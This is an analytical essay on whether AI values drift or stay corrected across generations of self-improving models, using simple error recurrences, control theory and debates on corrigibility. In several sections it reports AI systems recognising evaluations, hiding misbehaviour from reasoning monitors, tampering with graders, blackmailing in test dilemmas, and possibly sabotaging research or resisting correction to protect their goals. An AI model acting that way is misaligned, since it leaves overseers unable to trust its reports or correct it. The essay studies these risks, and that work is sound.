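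Suppose each generation adds 0.015 of error that tests can detect and 0.005 that they cannot, and developers remove 80% of the detectable error inherited from the previous generation. The detectable error levels off at about 0.019, but the hidden error reaches 0.10 after twenty generations and is still growing. Gillen warns that training against bad behavior may teach a model to pass the test without removing the cause. If a third of the apparent repairs only hide the error, the test results are the same, but the hidden error after twenty generations is about 0.19.

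The AI's help may not solve this, because the AI also has to guess what it will want under conditions it has not yet faced. Gillen gives examples from human psychology. People may follow a habit for years until they examine it and find they do not endorse it. Someone who seeks the approval of an imagined mentor may stop consulting the mentor once they know more than the mentor would.

One commenter asked why an AI could not notice such a change as it began and warn its developers. Gillen accepted that this could happen with gradual changes but expected many to be sudden, since a good reasoner might drop a habit as soon as it saw the habit was counterproductive. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit after they stop endorsing it, and that loss of religious faith often happens in stages. Gillen agreed that loss of faith was a decent analogy. The speed of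 the change matters because the AI would have to warn its developers while it still wanted to.

Gillen imagines flaws that would pass every available test, roughly judges how likely they are, and concludes that the iterative approach is "near guaranteed to fail". Gillen acknowledges that this method is hard to apply without bias and could overstate the risk. The argument is a good reason not to treat passed tests as proof of corrigibility, but it is much weaker support for the claim that failure is nearly certain.

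A related dispute concerns AI systems that treat corrections as evidence of what people want. If such an AI gave every correction equal weight, the 101st would move its estimate only about 1% of the way toward what that correction indicated. Gillen does not consider this lasting corrigibility, because the AI eventually stops deferring. A commenter replied that a good reasoner can always be corrected, because an objection it had given billion-to-one odds would make it look for a new explanation of what people want. That seems right if the AI has a mistaken belief about people, but it does not help if the AI no longer cares what they want.

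Gillen's criticism applies to several approaches that rely on repeated testing and repair, including Christiano's and a similar proposal by Max Harms to make corrigibility an AI's only goal. *AI Corrigibility Debate* introduces Gillen as a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Harms as a current one. Harms has since accepted that the image of a basin makes the plan look easier than it is. A small change to a network's weights may greatly change its corrigibility, and making a network slightly more corrigible may require an entirely different network. Harms still considers corrigibility a more forgiving target than human values as a whole. Harms told Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal.

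### Whose values the basin leads to

Even an AI that corrected itself perfectly would end up only with its overseers' preferences. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that overseers can be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or be careless with messages that an AI has optimized to persuade them.

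The total error therefore has two parts. Suppose an AI's values differ from its overseers' preferences by 0.20, and those preferences differ by another 0.10 in the same direction from what the overseers would want after careful reflection. If the AI halves the first gap in each generation, the total falls from 0.30 to 0.20, then to 0.15, and approaches 0.10. Reducing the remaining 0.10 requires a basin around human values as well as one around corrigibility. But if there is a basin around human values, an AI trained directly on an approximation of those values could also benefit from it, so corrigibility loses some of its advantage.

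One reply was that the basin around human values might be wide in some directions and narrow in others. People may be more likely to get broad principles of reasoning right than particular moral questions, and good principles can help people notice when they have applied them wrongly. A system that reasoned about values roughly as people do could then remove mistakes faster than it introduced them. Another commenter argued that corrigibility is valuable mainly because it avoids locking in a mistake, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about human values may make that guess permanent. Dai answered that overseers who dislike criticism could lock in their own mistakes. With a value-learning AI, developers might at least be able to inspect what it had learned and notice that it was unsafe.

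Overseers also change over time. The AI helps shape the society in which future overseers grow up, and those overseers then correct the AI. One commenter observed that this loop could have several stable endpoints. Each step might seem reasonable to people at the time and still lead to a society that people today would rightly reject. Knowing that the AI tends to follow its overseers would then be little help in predicting where the AI and society end up.

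### Proving that a successor keeps its goal

Another approach is to eliminate copying errors. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build a successor only after proving that it will serve the same goal. They called such agents "tiling" because each successor meets the same standard as its maker, like identical tiles repeated across a floor.

Suppose that agent A reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. A takes an action only if T proves that the action achieves a goal G. A now considers building agent B, which would follow the same rule with the same theory. A cannot check all of B's future actions individually, because B will face situations that A cannot foresee. It has to reason in general terms:

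1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, any action B takes will achieve G.

The second step causes the difficulty, because A has to prove it within T. By a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. If T could prove this for every statement P, it would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

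Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to T, and call the enlarged theory T*.
3. Since P is false in T*, it follows there that T does not prove P.
4. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T creates no contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency.
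5. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent.
6. Since adding "P is false" to T creates a contradiction, T proves P.

An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T_1 be T_0 plus the assumption that whatever T_0 proves is true, let T_2 add the same assumption about T_1, and so on. An agent that uses T_3 can approve one that uses T_2, which can approve one that uses T_1, which can approve one that uses T_0. The last agent cannot approve any successor in this way. Starting with T_100 allows 100 generations of successors, but each uses a weaker theory than the one before.

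Researchers later found ways around parts of this obstacle. Benja Fallenstein constructed an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one consistent, so the weaker theories need not run out. But Yudkowsky showed that too much trust causes its own problem. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button eventually. If it can prove that its successor will make sure this happens, it doesn't need to press the button itself. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

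Another response is to accept high confidence instead of proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that comes to trust its own future judgements in a precise sense. Gillen considers both tiling agents and logical induction good work on how a system changes as it reasons and modifies itself. But high confidence still leaves some chance of error in each generation. If each of 100 successors has an independent 99% chance of keeping the goal, the chance that all of them keep it is about 37%. Raising that to 90% requires a failure rate of about 0.1% per generation.

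Even a perfect proof would only preserve the first agent's goal. With no copying error, the recurrence becomes e_(n+1) = e_n, so any flaw in that goal would pass unchanged to every successor. The method also requires a formal statement of the goal, and nobody has written human intentions in that form.

### Why an AI might refuse to build a successor

Today's trained networks do not store their goals as statements that a successor could inherit. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would give a capable AI a reason not to improve itself, because a stronger system with different goals could threaten the AI that built it, just as it could threaten people.

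Copying the objective that programmers wrote would not remove the danger. If the objective rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a rival for resources. Even if both share one objective, they may learn different goals from it. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers provided more keys than chests, the AI still collected every key, although half were useless. Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The first AI would then consider its successor a failure, even though the successor made more paper clips.

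An AI would have to recognize this danger to act on it. Salib considers three abilities: recognizing the risk, improving AI, and aligning an improved AI. These could emerge in six orders, and the AI pauses in the three where it recognizes the risk before it can align an improved AI. Salib thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, and therefore predicts that progress will level off near human ability, at least if AI systems get to decide.

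An AI might avoid the problem by running many exact copies of itself, but Salib replies that copies with self-centered goals would also compete with one another. Faster hardware would be a safer improvement, though a much faster mind might develop different priorities. Competition could push AI systems to improve themselves despite the danger, but Salib thinks they might cooperate better than people do, since there may be few of them and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

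Joshua Gans reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper using formal economic models. He assumed that an AI could improve only by creating narrower systems specialized in gaining power, and that it could not solve alignment. Salib cites a 2017 review that called these assumptions highly debatable, and tries to make the argument without them.

The more serious weakness is that refusing might not prevent a successor. Models already do a growing share of AI research, and in 2026 progress sped up instead of leveling off. This shows that an AI's preferences may matter little while developers direct the work, though it does not refute Salib, whose prediction concerns systems that could act on their own preferences. If developers are going to build the next model anyway, an AI that wants to protect its goals has more to gain from influencing that model than from refusing to help. Salib recognizes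 part of this problem and suggests that AI systems might sabotage human research to prevent stronger systems from being built.

An AI that refused to build a successor would add no new error but would keep its existing error. A cautious AI might still accept small changes. If it accepted any change that moved its values by less than 0.01, fifty such changes in the same direction could move them by almost 0.5. An AI that refused a redesign in order to protect its goals would have the same reason to resist developers who tried to correct those goals.

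## Correction from outside the loop

An AI that protects its own goals has little reason to repair its successor's values, and an AI that is willing to repair them may misjudge what people want. In February 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that people steer a model's values throughout self-improvement instead of only setting them at the start. After each round, people would measure how far the model was from the intended values and push it back toward them.

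Millidge compares the usual picture of self-improvement to a rocket that engineers aim at Mars and never steer. Turbulence and uneven thrust would turn a tiny error in its angle into a miss of millions of kilometers, and the engineers might conclude that reaching Mars is impossible. Real spacecraft arrive because they measure their course and correct it on the way. Millidge thinks some pessimism about alignment assumes that nobody will correct the system once it starts improving itself, so its initial values have to be almost perfect.

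In the terms of the simple recurrence, let a be the factor by which the loop multiplies value error without outside help, and let k be the strength of the correction. Then

e_(n+1) = a e_n − k e_n

and the loop gain is a − k. With a = 1.1 and no correction, an error grows almost sevenfold in twenty generations. With k = 0.5, the gain is 0.6, and an initial error of 0.05 falls below 0.001 in eight generations.

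Millidge adds that feedback works even with a crude model of the system, and that a controller can be much simpler than what it controls. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature without calculating how the heat flows, so weaker AI systems might be able to steer stronger ones. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system, unlike a room, might tamper with its controller. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, also argues that alignment researchers should adopt formal control theory, because tests of particular models give no guarantee beyond the conditions tested.

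### Observing and adjusting the whole system

The proposal needs a target, measurements of the model's distance from it, a way to adjust the model, and a short delay between an error and the response. The target has to be definite enough to compute that distance, which raises the earlier problem of choosing a measure of value error.

Control engineers call a system observable if measurements of it over time are enough to work out its full state, and controllable if the available adjustments can bring it to any state. Both properties depend on how errors influence one another. In the earlier example, the next generation's flattery is half of this generation's flattery plus twice its scoring bias, and the scoring bias halves each generation.

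| If developers have access only to | Measuring it reveals | Adjusting it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Both errors | Flattery only |
| Scoring bias | Scoring bias only | Both errors |

If flattery is 0.30 in one generation and 0.35 in the next, the earlier scoring bias must have been (0.35 − 0.15)/2 = 0.10. Measuring scoring bias alone cannot reveal flattery, because flattery doesn't affect it. Developers can, however, remove both errors in two generations by retraining only the judge, briefly giving it the opposite bias. Retraining only the model's answers cannot change the judge. These methods require accurate knowledge of how strongly each error influences the next generation. If scoring bias actually added 1 unit of flattery instead of 2, the same two readings would imply a bias of 0.20.

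Real models are much harder to observe. Perrier describes the training process and a model's internal representations as high-dimensional and only partly observable. In his toy model, a safety score is a weighted sum of the model's parameters plus noise, so a change to the parameters that leaves the sum the same doesn't affect the score. Developers can run many tests, but each measures only one such sum.

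Millidge notes that developers can see all of a model's weights, internal activity and code, but expects that using this access fully will require large advances in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally. The main teams have since moved toward narrower goals. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Full observability therefore seems unlikely soon.

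Developers can adjust a model by retraining it, editing it, or steering its internal activity directly. Millidge's minimum requirement is that a larger adjustment moves the model further in the expected direction. Even this can be hard to ensure. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on the documents they trained on beforehand. A correction that worked on one generation might therefore have a different effect on the next.

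### Why old measurements can destabilize a loop

Suppose that the correction relies on a measurement that is h generations old:

e_(n+1) = a e_n − k e_(n−h)

The table shows how an initial error of 0.05 changes when a = 1.1 and k = 0.8. A positive error could mean that the model is too compliant, and a negative error could mean that it is too cautious. Correction starts once the first measurement is available.

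| Generation | No delay | One generation | Two generations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −0.021 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.000 | −0.040 | −0.015 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.002 | −0.092 |
| 10 | 0.000 | −0.011 | 0.096 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.003 | −0.221 |

With a delay of two generations, developers keep correcting for excessive compliance after the model has become too cautious. They then overcorrect in the other direction, and each swing is larger than the last.

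To find which corrections work, look for errors that multiply by a constant factor z in every generation. Substituting e_n = z^n into the recurrence gives

z^(h+1) − a z^h + k = 0

Complex solutions describe swings like those in the table. Every error dies away exactly when all the solutions are below 1 in size. This always requires k to be above a − 1, since a weaker correction removes less error than the growth adds. The upper limit on k depends on the delay. Without delay, k must be below a + 1. With a delay of one generation, the two solutions multiply to k, so k must be below 1. With a delay of two generations, k² + ak must be below 1.

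There is also a limit on a itself. By a theorem of Gauss and Lucas, the points where a polynomial's slope is zero lie within the region spanned by its solutions. Here the slope is

z^(h−1) × ((h + 1)z − ah)

which is zero at z = ah/(h + 1). If all the solutions are below 1 in size, this point must be too, so

a < 1 + 1/h

Once a reaches 1 + 1/h, no value of k stabilizes the loop. The next table gives the values of k that stabilize it when a = 1.1. The last column assumes that each generation also adds a disturbance of 0.02, which leaves a lasting error of 0.02/(1 − a + k). With a longer delay, developers must use a weaker correction, which increases the lasting error.

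| Delay in generations | Workable k | Lasting error is above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.59 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.41 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.24 | 0.144 |
| 10 | none | no limit |

These limits apply to a correction proportional to the old measurement. Millidge notes that engineers can partly compensate for delay by using the trend in an error to predict its next value. Developers who knew the value of a exactly, and remembered their own past corrections, could predict the current error from an old measurement and correct that instead. But prediction over many generations is sensitive to mistakes about a. Over ten generations, an uncorrected error grows 2.6-fold if a is 1.1 and fourfold if a is 1.15.

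### Faster progress and pauses

The delay is measured in generations, so its length in months depends on how quickly new generations arrive. METR estimated a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks for Anthropic in November 2026, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

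Suppose it takes six months to find and fix a flaw in a model's values. If generations arrive every six months, the delay is one generation, and a correction with k = 0.8 shrinks errors. If they arrive every three months, the delay is two generations, and the same correction makes errors grow. At 2.9 times the original pace, the delay would be almost three generations.

METR's figure does not directly measure how often generations arrive, and faster progress could also come in larger steps. If each generation did the work of two earlier ones, a would rise from 1.1 to 1.21 while the delay stayed at one generation. The workable range would then narrow only slightly, to between 0.21 and 1. AI might also speed up evaluation as much as development, leaving the delay in generations unchanged. Stability depends on whether evaluation and repair keep pace with development, which METR's estimate does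 not cover.

One case from 2026 suggests how long outside evaluation can take. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was published about 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

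A related threshold in Anthropic's safety policy covers progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic was saying only that it might do so imminently. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

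Unlike engineers controlling a rocket in flight, AI developers can remove the delay by pausing, which means holding back the next generation until they have measured and corrected the current one. In the example, a full pause widens the workable range for k to between 0.1 and 2.1, and waiting six months between generations instead of three restores the range of 0.1 to 1. Some flaws appear only after months of use, so a pause may work best if people keep using the current model during it. Millidge thinks a halt to AI progress as a whole is very unlikely, but expects that developers could manage pauses between rounds, especially if each round takes weeks or months anyway.

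### Biased measurements

Suppose that developers' tests show every error as 0.03 smaller than it is. With no delay, the correction then acts on e_n − 0.03, and the error settles at

e* = 0.03k/(1 − a + k)

For a = 1.1, the results are as follows.

| Strength of correction k | Lasting true error | Lasting measured error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| 1.1 | 0.033 | 0.003 |

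Going from the weakest correction to the strongest cuts the measured error by 90% but the true error by only 45%. Millidge mentions integral control as a remedy for persistent deviations. It keeps adjusting as long as any measured error remains, so here it would bring the measured error to zero but leave a true error of exactly 0.03. Beyond a certain point, developers gain more from better tests than from stronger correction.

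A larger problem arises if training raises the model's measured score without improving the model. Let c be the true improvement per unit of measured improvement. The loop gain is then a − kc. With a = 1.1 and k = 0.5, the gain is 0.6 if c = 1, and errors stop shrinking once c falls to 0.2. If c is −0.3, the gain is 1.25, so errors grow faster than they would without correction. This could happen if a model learned to please its evaluators, which is itself a flaw.

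Raising k may also lower c. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study this with a model of natural selection among AI systems, in which people restrict the systems they judge to be self-serving but sometimes judge wrongly. Selection favors genuine compliance only if the penalties are strong enough to discourage self-serving behavior but not so strong that appearing compliant becomes more advantageous than complying. They cite an experiment in which penalizing a model for misbehavior visible in its written reasoning led it to conceal the misbehavior. In their theory, alignment that depends on restrictions can erode once the restrictions end. In the recurrence, the gain likewise returns to a when k drops to zero.

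Attempts to make models forget dangerous information are another example of a measurement improving more than the model. After this "unlearning", a model scores worse on questions about the subject, as intended. But Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested several unlearning methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

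### How far alignment training carries over

The most direct evidence about c comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The study measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas that gave it the chance. It then compared several kinds of training data.

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
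|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better-reasoned responses | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | near zero |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped little, even though the situations closely resembled the test. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values worked much better. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so c was close to zero outside the test situations. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training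 data.

The advice data generalized better. In these conversations the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the data were quite unlike the test. The resulting model still matched the best results on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the separate audit. Answer quality mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), misaligned actions rose to 19%.

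In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for a loop, where every correction has to survive later training, but these experiments covered only one generation.

Lindsey gave a less favorable assessment in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues searched for the methods that generalized best, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they suggest that c varies widely between methods, so developers would have to estimate it for each correction, using situations not used to design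 the training.

### When a model can affect its own measurements

The chief objection to Millidge's proposal is that a capable AI may influence the measurements meant to correct it, most simply by behaving better when it recognizes a test. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found signs that it recognized tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put its internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. The descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Such recognition makes good test results less informative, though it does not prove that a model would act differently elsewhere. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, METR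 (2026) was concerned that this awareness could weaken the alignment assessment.

Measurement may also become harder as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some systems have interfered with evaluation directly. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

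Millidge replies that a mostly aligned AI would want to stay aligned, so it would accept pauses and at least not work against its overseers. Current models may meet this condition. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub) considers most of them "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

How aligned a model has to be depends on how quickly its cooperation declines. Suppose that a model with error e lets its overseers see only a share 1 − e of that error. Then

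e_(n+1) = a e_n − k(1 − e_n)e_n

and errors shrink only if e is below 1 − (a − 1)/k. With a = 1.1 and k = 0.5, any model with an error below 0.8 recovers. With k = 0.15, the limit is 0.33. A merely adequate correction therefore needs a much better-aligned model to begin with. The calculation also assumes that cooperation declines smoothly. A model that conceals one particular goal completely could have a small error and still be beyond correction, as in the earlier dispute over corrigibility.

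A commenter on the proposal objected that Millidge had misread the pessimists. According to the commenter, they mainly fear that the first capable AI will already have the wrong goals and will accept correction only while it is too weak to benefit from resisting. They are less concerned that small deviations will grow from one generation to the next. If they are right, feedback would seem to work until it suddenly stopped working, and good results in early generations would be weak evidence about later ones. The commenter, who did not share this pessimism, estimated that human oversight and automated alignment research make up more than 80% of feedback control in practice.

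### Oversight that falls behind

Two formal models from 2026 describe what happens when correction has to keep up with a changing world. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus on the human effort of checking AI work. Let A be the alignment of AI systems, from 0 to 1, and let T be the share of human time that goes to steering and checking them. The gap G measures how far the range of tasks that AI can do cheaply exceeds the range that people can afford to verify. Alignment then changes at the rate

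dA/dt = T(1 − A) − ηGA

where η (eta) is the sensitivity of alignment to the gap. Setting the rate to zero gives the level at which alignment settles:

A* = T/(T + ηG)

With η = 1, the results are as follows.

| Gap G | Alignment with T = 0.1 | Alignment with T = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.38 |

If the gap doubles, people have to double their effort to keep alignment at the same level. If they stop checking, alignment decays exponentially toward zero. Delay makes checking more expensive, because the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage times the wait until the true outcome is known, divided by the expert's experience. Long waits therefore put tasks beyond the budget for verification and widen the gap. Automation can widen it further by removing the routine work through which junior staff become experts.

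Using AI to check AI lowers the measured cost, but a checker that shares the blind spots of the system it checks will miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues represent this by multiplying η by a large penalty. Suppose that AI checkers reduce the measured gap from 0.4 to 0.1, but the penalty is 10. With T = 0.5, alignment would fall from 0.56 to 0.33 even though the measured gap shrank. The outcome depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which is an assumption. With a penalty of 2, alignment would instead rise to 0.71.

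In Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the target itself moves. A personal AI assistant learns its user's values at a rate λ (lambda) and pulls the user toward its own, slightly outdated picture of them with strength α. The user also adapts to society's changing conditions at a rate w. If the values that suit those conditions move at a steady speed v, the long-run distances are

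user behind the norms: v(α + λ)/(λw)

AI behind the user: v/λ

With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the user is 0.08 behind the norms and the AI is another 0.02 behind the user. Without the AI's influence, the user would be 0.04 behind the norms. If the norms change twice as fast, all of these distances double.

The AI's distance from the user does not depend on α, the strength of the AI's influence on the user. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the user falls 0.20 behind the norms, but the AI stays 0.02 behind the user. A developer who measured only how well the assistant matched its user would not notice the user falling behind. Users also recover more slowly from a sudden change in norms as α rises. The equations imply that the slowest part of the user's error takes about 14 steps to halve without AI influence, 32 with α = 0.1 and 89 with α = 0.5. In a simulation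 of an extreme shock, users under strong influence remained poorly adapted and kept relying on their assistants, which still matched them closely. Tomašev and colleagues call the general danger "value lock-in".

The two models lead to different advice. Catalini and colleagues want people to spend more effort on checking or make each hour of it more effective. In the model of moving norms, the remedy is an assistant that updates faster or influences its user less. For example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the user's lag from 0.08 to 0.048. Researchers have not fitted either model to data from AI development. Both models also leave out the instability that delayed correction can cause. However fast the gap or the norms change, errors in these models grow only in proportion or level off, but a developer who acts on measurements several generations old could make errors grow exponentially.

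## Estimating the conditions from data

To apply the stability conditions, developers would have to estimate a loop's gain and disturbance from real lineages. Watching the error in a single lineage is rarely enough, because either a high gain or a large disturbance can make it rise. Experiments on planted traits have mostly reported whether a trait grew or faded, without separating the two causes.

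### Planting a known error

Researchers can separate gain from disturbance by running two groups of lineages under the same training recipe. They leave the control group's first models unchanged and fine-tune the planted group's first models on bad examples until their value error rises by a known amount, the dose. They then test every model in every generation. The table shows the average errors for a loop with a gain of 0.8 and a disturbance of 0.02.

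| Generation | Control group | Planted group | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.220 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.068 | 0.196 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.021 |

The disturbance is the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the gap between them. Dividing one gap by the gap before it gives the gain, 0.160/0.200 = 0.8. The control group's errors then give the disturbance, 0.060 − 0.8 × 0.050 = 0.020, and the error floor is 0.020/(1 − 0.8) = 0.10. Both groups are approaching this floor, but looking at only one would be misleading, because the control group's error nearly doubles, which looks like amplification, while the planted group's error halves, which looks like repair.

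Each group needs several lineages because training is partly random. The generations within a lineage are not independent observations, since an unlucky generation affects all the later ones. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) deals with a similar problem in chains of language models that pass a message along. It ran each of 20 starting texts through 15 transmissions, repeated this five times, and analyzed the results with a statistical model that gives each chain its own baseline. Treating every message as a separate observation would have overstated the precision.

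More than two starting points allow a regression. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had models repeatedly rephrase, continue or take inspiration from 20 human-written texts. They ran five chains per text for 50 generations, scored each text for properties such as toxicity and length, and fitted a line that predicts the final score from the initial one. If the scores follow the simple recurrence, then after n generations

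slope = g^n and intercept = d(1 − g^n)/(1 − g)

Dividing the intercept by 1 − slope gives the fixed point, d/(1 − g), for any number of generations. Long chains are good for locating this point, but the gain is easier to measure from short ones. With a gain of 0.9, the slope after 50 generations is about 0.005, too close to zero to measure. Perez and colleagues found that open-ended instructions pulled texts toward a fixed point more strongly than narrow ones did, and that the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. The models in their study never changed, so these results describe texts, not the values of successive models.

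### What one short lineage can show

Suppose a developer has only one lineage, which has settled near its floor and moves only because each generation adds a random error. The standard error of the estimated gain after n generations is roughly

√((1 − g²)/n)

For a true gain of 0.9 and ten generations, the standard error is √(0.19/10), or about 0.14. A 95% interval around an estimate of 0.9 would run from about 0.63 to 1.17, so the developer could not tell a gain of 0.9 from one of 1.1. Separating 0.9 from 1 by two standard errors would take about 76 generations.

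The estimated gain is also too low on average, which makes the loop look more stable than it is. The analyst has to estimate the floor from the same few points, so the estimated floor lies near them wherever the true floor is. The lineage therefore seems to return to its floor faster than it does. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the approximate bias as −(1 + 3g)/n. For a gain g of 0.9 and n = 10 generations, the bias is −0.37, so the average estimate would be around 0.53. They caution that the formula is inaccurate for series this short, but the bias is certainly large.

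Simulation can correct the downward bias in the estimated gain. For each possible true gain, the method generates 10,000 artificial series, estimates the gain of each, and works out which true gain best corresponds to a given estimate. With 15 observations, estimates above 0.5 correspond to true gains close to 1, so a developer who calculates a gain of 0.55 from 15 generations should not be reassured. The correction raises the variance of the estimates by about half. It also assumes a stable process and never returns a value above 1, so it cannot reveal a loop in which errors grow.

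Planted errors give the analyst a large signal to follow. Suppose the gap between one planted and one control lineage starts at 0.2, and each generation adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each lineage. If the gain is 0.9, following this pair for ten generations estimates the gain with a standard error of about 0.06, and following five pairs reduces that to about 0.03. The controls are needed because, with a planted lineage alone, the analyst would again have to estimate the floor, and the standard error would be about 0.15.

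The gap in a stable loop shrinks toward zero, so the analyst does not need to fit a floor. Leaving out the floor also reduces the bias. For a settled series with no fitted constant, *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) gives a bias of about −2g/n, which is −0.18 in the example instead of −0.37. A large planted error reduces the bias further, but the gain estimated from it may not hold for small errors.

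### Noise in the tests

So far, the calculations have assumed that tests measure value error exactly. If they don't, a regression across lineages underestimates the gain. Let the reliability be the share of the variation in measured error that reflects real differences between models. Random measurement noise spreads out the starting errors without affecting the next generation, so the slope becomes

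measured gain = true gain × reliability

With a reliability of 0.7, a true gain of 1.1 appears as 0.77, so a loop that amplifies errors seems to correct them quickly.

A test could easily have a reliability of 0.7. Suppose models misbehave in about 5% of situations, and the true rate varies between lineages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A test with 280 situations then has a reliability of about 0.7. With 2,500 situations it rises to about 0.95, and a true gain of 1.1 appears as 1.05. Researchers can estimate the reliability by giving each model two separate tests and comparing the scores, and then divide the measured gain by that estimate.

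Another remedy uses an instrument, a quantity that is related to the true error but not to the noise in its measurement. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, recommend instruments for noisy data on AI progress. In an experiment with planted errors, the dose is a natural instrument, because the researchers chose it before any test took place. The estimate is

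gain = Cov(next error, dose)/Cov(current error, dose)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. With two groups, this is the same as dividing one gap by the previous gap. Random noise makes the estimate less precise but does not systematically lower it.

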